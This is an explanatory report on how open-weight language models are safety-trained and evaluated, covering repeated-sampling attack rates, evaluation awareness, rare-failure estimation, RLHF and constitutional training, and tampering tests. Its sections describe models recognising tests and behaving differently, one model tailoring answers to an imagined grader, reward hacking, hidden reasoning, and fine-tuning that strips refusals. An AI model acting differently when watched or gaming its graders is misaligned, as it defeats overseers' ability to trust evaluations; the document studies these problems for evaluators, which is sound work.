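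Angell and colleagues measured how often five small open models give a harmful answer when the same request is repeated. They used 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, and Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27%. A leaderboard based on single answers would have ranked Llama and Qwen as equals, with Phi-4 only slightly ahead.

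Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure is only a guide. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request works one time in a hundred, in which case an attacker can repeat any request until it works. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repetition is useless and the attacker has to search for a request that works. Attackers also learn from refusals, and a skilled one may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies.

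A claim about attacks should state how many attempts the testers made on each request, what methods they used and what access they had. If a bank locks an account after ten refused requests, the relevant figure for its chatbot is the success rate over ten attempts. Nobody can impose such a limit on someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can also alter the model itself, and tests that use only prompts miss what this makes possible. Measuring it requires a tampering evaluation, which tests the model after someone has changed its weights or internal activations.

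### When a model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This may be false, because a model may recognise that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and act differently. If so, a larger test would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

In 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, compared several models using a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario threatening its goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test and adjusting its answers, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's closed model Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, so the problem is not limited to Chinese or open models. A low score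 is not necessarily good news, since Neo's researchers attributed DeepSeek's to weaker reasoning. The Next Web does not give the number of trials or explain how Neo decided that a model had adjusted its answers, so these percentages are best treated as rough.

Other measurements differ widely. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed on similar scenarios almost never mentioned a test. Awareness also disappeared, even in capable models, after the researchers deleted metacognitive instructions (prompts to reflect on one's own thinking) from the system prompt. By contrast, *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, from the biology benchmark company LatchBio, reports that Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, a habit LatchBio had not noticed in any other model. LatchBio was testing scientific ability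 rather than safety, but a model that tailors its answers to an imagined grader may behave differently when a clerk uses it.

Evaluators can't rely on searching a model's output for remarks about being tested, because a model may distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, looking for a pattern in each model's internal activations that separates test prompts from real users' messages. Given one prompt of each kind, the best pattern for each model ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of awareness in the text. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted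 which answers would mention a test.

The internal signal may be weaker evidence of awareness than it seems, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such patterns respond mainly to the layout of benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model scored 0.714 on the same scale, against 0.819 for people. Once the researchers separated layout from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had looked capable did no better than guessing. Researchers also disagree about what drives awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal signal grows with model size across 15 models, after excluding the Qwen family because it did not fit the pattern. Nayan and colleagues found that training to follow instructions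 mattered more than size.

Deployers most need to know whether behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt presented the situation as real. The first drop is what one would expect if models behave better under observation, but the second does not fit the idea that they are careful in tests and careless in use. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. The effects also varied widely between models. One model's compliance fell by 44 percentage points under one of these framings, while calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's by 30 points.

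A model's behaviour also seems to depend on which kind of test it recognises. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B as it answered risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe as well as safer, so an evaluator can't correct the results with a standard adjustment.

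Training a model not to mention tests would not solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a harmless programming convention more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65 points more often. Because the researchers built this behaviour in, the experiment shows that a hidden difference is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary models.

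More realistic tests are the most promising remedy so far. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Replayed real conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three of the study's measures of awareness. Evaluators can also check for test awareness by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, reports similar rates except in the jailbreak tests, and adds that a model may know it is being tested without saying so.

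A hospital that tests a model with its own past letters, in their usual format and without mentioning a test, avoids most of these cues. Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller concern when testing for omitted allergies than when testing for deception or misuse, where the scenarios tend to be contrived.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too serious to tolerate even once in a million uses, and direct testing can't rule them out at a reasonable cost. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

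Importance sampling is a way to estimate a model's failure rate with fewer samples. Researchers make a copy of the model that fails more often, collect the copy's failures, and scale each one down by how much more likely the copy was than the original to produce it. If the copy is a thousand times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method requires access to the model's internals and exact token probabilities, which an open-weight model provides.

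Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the weights instead and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. Their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as brute-force sampling for the rarest events in the setting that was easiest to check. They tested it on models that were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the answers takes so much computation. On the smaller model, an estimate for an event rarer than 1 in 10 million could typically be wrong by a factor of about 16.

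The main danger is a copy that fails in different ways from the original. If the original occasionally fails in a way that the copy almost never does, the estimate may be too low with nothing to indicate the error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring such methods by the consequences of their errors, since underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates can waste auditing effort. Underestimates are clearly worse for a safety certificate.

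In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers for which the model's internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. The efficiency gain depends on how informative those signals are.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on how often a model fails on a given prompt. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, so they search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true failure rate, however poor the search, but it can never prove that the model is safe. The method also assumes that a partly written answer that is already harmful stays harmful whatever follows. This is reasonable for instructions for making a weapon, but not for a summary that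 has left out an allergy, because the next sentence might mention it.

These guarantees and most of the estimates apply to a single prompt and depend on the judge being right. A hospital's greater uncertainty is usually about which letters will arrive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by measuring the failure probability of many individual queries and extrapolating from the worst of them to a much larger deployment. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble past ones and that the sample already includes queries from the extreme tail. Even a new letter template could break the first assumption. For now, rare-event methods are more useful for finding faults to fix than for supporting a number on a certificate.

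### Deciding how much is enough

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones when the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. They were discussing dangerous capabilities, where a model that clearly fails an easy task is unlikely to be a threat. A hospital can use the same approach to reject a bad tool early. Three missed allergies in the first 100 letters would all but rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the hospital would have no reason to pay for the other 2,900 tests.

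If the tool passes, the hospital has to decide what failure rate it can accept, given what happens after a failure. For a summary that a nurse always checks against the original letter, 3,000 varied cases may be enough. If nobody checks, even 30,000 may be too few, and keeping the nurse would probably be cheaper than testing for much rarer failures.

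## How are open models trained to be safe, and what does that training guarantee?

Developers use much the same methods to make open and closed models safe. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text and will continue a phishing email as readily as a recipe. It learns to refuse later, in post-training. This training does not guarantee safety, so a bank or hospital needs to do far more testing of its own than it would with a guarantee. What each method optimises helps explain why there is none.

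### Training on human comparisons

Most current methods descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI popularized in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In RLHF, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them.

Good demonstrations take a long time to write, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the model next produces pairs of answers, and a person picks the better one in each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

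P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training reduces the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l) across all the comparisons, where r_w is the score of the answer the person chose and r_l is the score of the other.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot whether it is safe to double a dose of painkillers. In answer A, the chatbot tells the patient to ask a pharmacist first. In answer B, it says doubling the dose is fine. The labeller picks A. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the reward model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once they reach 1.5 and −0.5, the gap is 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

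In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r − β·KL

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the new model writes, of log(new probability / old probability). The constant β sets how strongly training penalises this drift. Without the penalty, the model tends towards reward hacking, which means finding strange answers that score well but that no labeller would like. This happens because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement.

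The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

In the painkiller example, suppose the starting model gives the dangerous answer B 20% of the time and A the rest. With β = 0.5, the two-point gap in scores divides the odds of B by e^4, or about 55, so the trained model gives B about 0.5% of the time. That is a large improvement, but any finite gap in scores leaves B some probability. The 0.5% figure is also the ideal result of training, for a question on which the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

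Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above expresses each answer's score through the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can train directly on the comparisons. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, gives the loss for one comparison as

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

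where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference copy, normally the starting model. At first the two are identical and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41. The method needs less computing power and has fewer parts that can go wrong, which matters to a small team such as a bank's.

### Training on written principles

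RLHF leaves the standard of good behaviour mostly implicit in thousands of human choices, while constitutional training puts it in writing. Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), and *Institutional AI* (2026) plainly describes its two stages.

Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, the model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produced two answers to each request, and an AI judge picked the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The rest worked like RLHF, except that the judge's choices replaced human feedback on harmlessness, though not on helpfulness.

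Rounds of criticism and revision made the answers progressively less harmful, and criticising an answer before rewriting it worked better than rewriting it directly. Crowdworkers judged the final models at least as harmless as those trained on human labels. In a test with 438 comparisons, the trend suggested that AI judges with more than 52 billion parameters would perform about as well as preference models trained on human choices. Many open models now have far more than 52 billion parameters.

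An example from Zhang's replication shows how much the training depends on the principle and the judge. A user asks which bank robbers have been the most effective over the years. One answer apologises and claims that the question would take immense research. The other says that robbery is a serious crime and that success is no reason to celebrate it. The judge, GPT-4o, was given the principle of choosing the answer with less toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. It chose the first answer, so the training rewarded a rather implausible excuse. An anti-fraud team at a bank might well ask such a question and want a real answer.

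A constitution can contain strict rules or leave room for judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's newer constitution describes rules as predictable and easier to evaluate, but able to produce bad results in situations nobody foresaw. Regulated firms will probably prefer rules for the parts that an examiner may check.

### Training to reason over a policy

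For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a third method, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. As OpenAI described it in 2024, a model receives the policy with a request and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the policy selects good examples. The developer then trains the model on those examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn both what the policy contains and how to apply it. Reinforcement learning follows, again using a judge with access to the policy.

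OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's written reasoning directly, because earlier research had found that models trained this way could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. A deployer can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the reasoning may contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's policies, so the company advises against showing it to users without filtering or summarising it.

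### What open developers disclose

Recent technical reports describe a shift from human labels towards AI judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that, for tasks without a checkable answer, the developer replaced conventional reward models with the language model itself, which scores answers against rubrics (written marking criteria) and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But a model that leaves an allergy out of a summary may also miss that omission when it scores one.

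Moonshot has published more about safety training for Kimi K2 than for its next model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes human-written prompts on risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attacking model turns these into jailbreaks, for example by wrapping a request in role-play or an academic discussion, and a judge decides whether each one succeeded. For open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 ranks its own answers against rubrics, including a core set listed in an appendix. Moonshot can mark some rubrics as mandatory, but the model "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", so they may not be mandatory in the sense a compliance officer would expect.

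The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that AI judges score general tasks by "Kimi's internal value criteria". Its examples include helpfulness, relevance, the look of generated documents and strict instruction following, but not safety. Moonshot may still have trained K2.5 for safety, perhaps by carrying over K2's methods, but those examples give a buyer little evidence of it. NVIDIA's model card for *Kimi-K2.6*, a later version, lists the text training data's size, collection method and labelling method as "Undisclosed".

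Two public-interest developers offer more to inspect. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative trained its open model Apertus with an approach similar to constitutional training, using principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. The American non-profit Ai2 publishes versions of its Olmo and Tulu models from before preference training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues used several of these versions as starting points for their own training method in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026).

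| Developer and model | How preferences or safety rules enter training | What a buyer can learn about the standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Reasoning over a safety policy; a fixed priority order for conflicting instructions | The model should follow OpenAI's safety policies, which cover such things as hateful content and illicit advice |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Human-written risk prompts, automated jailbreaks, and self-scoring against rubrics | Core rubrics and examples of risk categories |
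| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | AI judges for general tasks | Examples of the "internal value criteria", with safety not among them |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Self-scoring against rubrics, with few human annotations | The role of the rubrics, but not their content in the account of the method |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | An approach similar to constitutional training | The source of the principles, Swiss constitutional values |
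| Ai2, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training | How the model behaved before preference training, since anyone can download and test that version |

Older releases from other developers used the earlier methods. In 2024, Meta used direct preference optimisation for Llama 3 and Google used RLHF for Gemma 2. Alibaba combined direct preference optimisation with reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek changed its method, so a firm can't assume that a developer's current model was trained the same way as its older ones.

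These reports describe training methods in much more detail than the standards the training enforces. A bank's validator can learn that a judge scored the model's answers, and sometimes how, but usually not whether the scoring covered complaints handling or fair lending.

### What constitutional training does to small open models

Small models are the easiest for a hospital to run in-house, but constitutional training works less well on them. Zhang applied the method to Llama 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 revised conversations and then 5,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. The attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, which is still high given how much room there was for improvement. Zhang had trained the starting version only to follow instructions, without Meta's own safety training.

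The model also became less useful. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. Users who ask follow-up questions would therefore notice a larger decline than the average suggests. Some answers also ended by repeating the same polite closing sentence. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers, which the small model had learned to imitate. Cleaning the training data might have prevented it, but Zhang did not test that.

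The first stage of constitutional training depends on a model's ability to criticise its own answers, which varies widely between models. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after suppressing their trained refusals. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers, without any further training. The two models built on Llama improved the most, and one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, stopped giving harmful answers in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little. They often failed to identify the harm in their own answers, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better.

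Part of that difference may come from the experiment itself, because suppressing refusals barely affected the Llama-based models' general abilities but damaged those of the other two. Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. All four models still did fairly well on a multiple-choice safety test. Models evidently find it easier to recognise harm in a multiple-choice question than in their own writing, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can supervise its own training.

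### Why the method does not give a guarantee

A vendor may tell a hospital that a model is safe because it went through RLHF or constitutional training. The hospital can reasonably infer that the model refuses more harmful requests than it did before the training, but not its failure rate or an upper limit on that rate.

These methods improve the average reward, which rare failures hardly affect. Suppose a disastrous answer lowers the reward by ten points but occurs once in 100,000 requests. Eliminating it would raise the average by only 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the noise in training. Even a perfectly optimised model still has some chance of giving the bad answer, as the painkiller example showed. Only tests on the finished model can establish an upper limit on how often it does.

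The average also covers only the requests that appear in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers first fine-tuned it on code with security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless on up to about 43,000 examples. In the standard test, misbehaviour fell steadily as the number of examples grew, but when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, the model still misbehaved after the largest amount of training.

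The fault in that experiment was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models have a similar one. But a deployer nearly always adds its own system prompt, and the developer can't have trained the model with that exact prompt.

Another weakness is that general-purpose labellers and judges compare answers for helpfulness, tone and obvious harm. A labeller who sees two summaries of a discharge letter, but not the letter itself, may well prefer the shorter, clearer one, even if it is shorter because it leaves out an allergy. The reward model would then learn to favour the omission. A labeller with no training in lending law is unlikely to notice that a friendly explanation of a refused loan leaves out something the bank must disclose.

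A constitution lists principles but does not determine how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of applying them to pairs of answers: having a language model judge each pair, and having the principles decide by majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When different models did the voting, their results agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model. A certificate that names a constitution would therefore also have to name the judge and the procedure, and it would still describe only the training, not the resulting behaviour.

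Some developers acknowledge that training does not guarantee a model will follow its principles. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model for "sovereign" use, meaning that it should be governed by principles a country can inspect rather than by a company's private ones. Its developers trained it on an openly written constitution but make "no claim of complete or guaranteed adherence".

### What a written standard is good for

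A written standard gives an auditor something to test against, even without a guarantee that the model will follow it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes the general point that stated principles make a model's norms easier to audit and revise. If a hospital's policy says that every summary must list all recorded allergies, a tester can count violations and apply the rule of three, which isn't possible when the only standard is that labellers preferred an answer.

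Writing the policy can also expose disagreements early. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The proposal is for national models, but a bank could do the same when its fraud and customer-service teams want different things from one assistant. The paper also warns that a national model without a deliberate constitution may default to the norms of the leading AI companies. Using another company's model as a judge could have the same effect. In Zhang's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o settled every question that the written principles left open.

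The simplest way for a deployer to apply its own policy is to put it in the system prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system instructions over the deployer's more specific "developer" instructions, and developer instructions over a user's requests. In OpenAI's tests, both gpt-oss models were generally worse at this than o4-mini, one of its closed models. OpenAI said that system messages may therefore be a weaker defence against jailbreaks in gpt-oss, but that deployers can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

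With open weights, a firm can also train the model to follow the firm's policy more closely. Bell and colleagues developed a method that teaches a model to follow whatever principles it is given at the time of use. The model drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles, and writes a final version, all in one response. The researchers trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 125 general principles, such as being friendly, and tested them on new principles. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models, which had the same principles in their system prompts.

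Bell and colleagues tested the models with adversarial questions and published professional standards from medicine and finance, which is closer to what a regulated firm needs. The new models won 63% to 91% of comparisons in medicine and 52% to 82% in finance, again against the original models with a system prompt. The researchers also trained a conventional constitutional model from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and their own version beat it in 79% of financial comparisons. That figure fell to 59% when the constitutional model also received the financial principles in its system prompt. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from lacking the relevant rules, which a deployer can add to the prompt.

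The better of two answers may still break a rule, so Bell and colleagues counted explicit violations as well as win rates. On general principles, all five models committed significantly fewer violations than with a system prompt alone, but in both medicine and finance the reduction was significant only for Tulu and Mistral. Mistral had won just 51.5% of comparisons in finance, which is close to chance, so a bank that looked only at win rates would have missed the reduction in its violations, which matters more.

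The AI judge's results also call for some caution. The researchers hired 162 people to check the judge, and these annotators preferred the new models in 85% of comparisons, against 91% for the judge. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the others only 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the set of principles. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and Bell and colleagues recommend that experts in the field check both the answers and the reasoning before any real deployment.

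A bank could do most of this training without sending its data to an outside judge. With the original Tulu model as the judge during reinforcement learning, the trained model's win rate over a system prompt was 89%, compared with 95% with a stronger judge. Both versions had first learned the format from examples that GPT-4.1 helped write. The new models cost more to run because they produced about 1,400 tokens per request, compared with about 240 for the originals.

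The training did not seem to reduce safety. On a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time both before and after it. This was shown only for this method and these models, so a firm that trains a model on its own policy still has to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

When an answer goes wrong, a reviewer can read the written checks, though Bell and colleagues could not rule out that the stated reasoning differs from what produced the answer. Their method also has no explicit way to rank one principle above another. A hospital can supply one rule that summaries stay under a hundred words and another that they list every allergy, but it can't use the method to specify that the allergy rule always takes priority.

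## Do open-weight developers test their models deeply enough?

Since training can't guarantee safety, a firm has to rely on tests of the finished model, including tests of what happens when someone alters it. Few developers of open-weight models have published such tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

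The US research institute RAND published the review in May 2026. Its summary gives the reasoning behind the four practices, which is that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, and these miss risks specific to open weights. The summary doesn't define the practices or name the successful family, which was probably gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned versions before release, and Casper also worked on the RAND review.

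A count like this partly measures what developers choose to publish, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that kept its test results private from one that never ran the test. "Most met none" therefore doesn't mean that most did no safety testing. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, because it can't put an unpublished test in its validation file.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, also describes testing under malicious fine-tuning as necessary but "currently uncommon in practice". It cites both the RAND review and Casper and colleagues, so it is more a sign of agreement than new evidence.

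### What a tampering evaluation involves

In a tampering evaluation, testers first decide what skills, data and computing power the attacker they imitate would have. They alter a copy of the model as that attacker might, run the same tests on the copy and the original, and compare both with other models the attacker could have used instead. The comparison with other models matters because a release adds little risk if equally capable tools are already easy to get.

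Among open developers, Z.ai has made the fullest public case for this practice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights. It says developers should also test other changes, such as steering a model's internal activations, merging it with another model, or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision).

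They sort attackers into four groups: ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Attackers in one group can also use another group's work. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download.

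There is no standard way to run these tests. Casper and colleagues point out that the results depend on the attacker's training settings, that researchers measure effort in steps, tokens or computing power, and that safeguards that survive one attack often fail against another. Two recent toolkits automate some of the work, but neither covers the full range of attacks. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well only against the attacks they expect.

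A failed tampering attack shows only that particular testers failed, with their methods and budget. Tse and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they say that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on a model's worst behaviour. A failed attack is still much better evidence than a refusal from the unmodified model, because an attacker with the weights can train the refusal away.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

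*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it in August 2025, by fine-tuning copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had not reached the indicative thresholds for "High" capability in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks, which are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI trained the biology copy on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and the hacking copy on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system.

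They also tested a version with only its refusals trained away. This helps show whether a model scores low on a dangerous task because it can't do the task or because it refuses. For an open model, a low score is reassuring only if the model can't do the task, since users can train the refusals away.

Even the altered models stayed below the High threshold, and they scored below o3, which was also below High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

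OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and other outside experts to examine the method. METR (2025) received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a rehearsal on o4-mini, a closed model. METR reviewed the method and the published results but did not assess the open-weight model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Recommendations also had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days.

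METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. One was to check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. This check mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so whether a model counted as High could well depend on its ProtocolQA score. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it, and reran all the models. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test, and published more detail on refusals and on the attackers it had in mind.

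OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not how close the results came to stopping the release.

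The attackers OpenAI considered also had limited resources. The study would not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. It also would not cover what later training methods make possible, and outsiders will have those methods long after the study is out of date.

Of the five measures of evaluation depth, the study is strong on adversarial effort and, for its two subjects, on matching what an attacker might run. It is weak on independence because OpenAI ran the tests, set the thresholds and made the decision. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one material edit, which removed a reference to an earlier draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

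### Has anyone done the same since?

None of the later releases described here comes with a comparable published study. Meta came fairly close with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the model with three established open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on hacking, chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what was already available, so it released the model.

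The report is unusually clear about its test settings. On 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, the new model solved 10 and the other three solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. But if those machines were a random sample of similar ones, a model that failed on all ten could still succeed on up to about 26% of the rest, using the same 95% limit as the rule of three.

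Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its evaluation because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can fine-tune a model and share it with everyone else. The omission might matter because, in some of Meta's hacking challenges, models gave general advice instead of attempting the attack, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. Meta acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and said it planned to add this to future reports.

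Comparing each release only with existing open models can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If each new model is slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass, although the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether a series of small increases has added up to a large one.

Z.ai took another approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release, but they mention no tampering test of GLM-5.3. Staging does let a developer act on what outsiders find while it can still withhold the weights.

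### How closed developers compare

By late 2026 the leading closed developers were giving outside evaluators much more access than METR had for gpt-oss. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

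OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Closed developers also test models without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer's biology tests used "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual refusals, along with expert baselines and tests from outside specialists such as SecureBio. These tests provide some of the same information as malicious fine-tuning, although a closed developer has less need to know what strangers could do by retraining the model.

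Access to a developer's offices doesn't ensure complete reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard. These were among the most detailed reports published that spring, but each left out useful details that another included.

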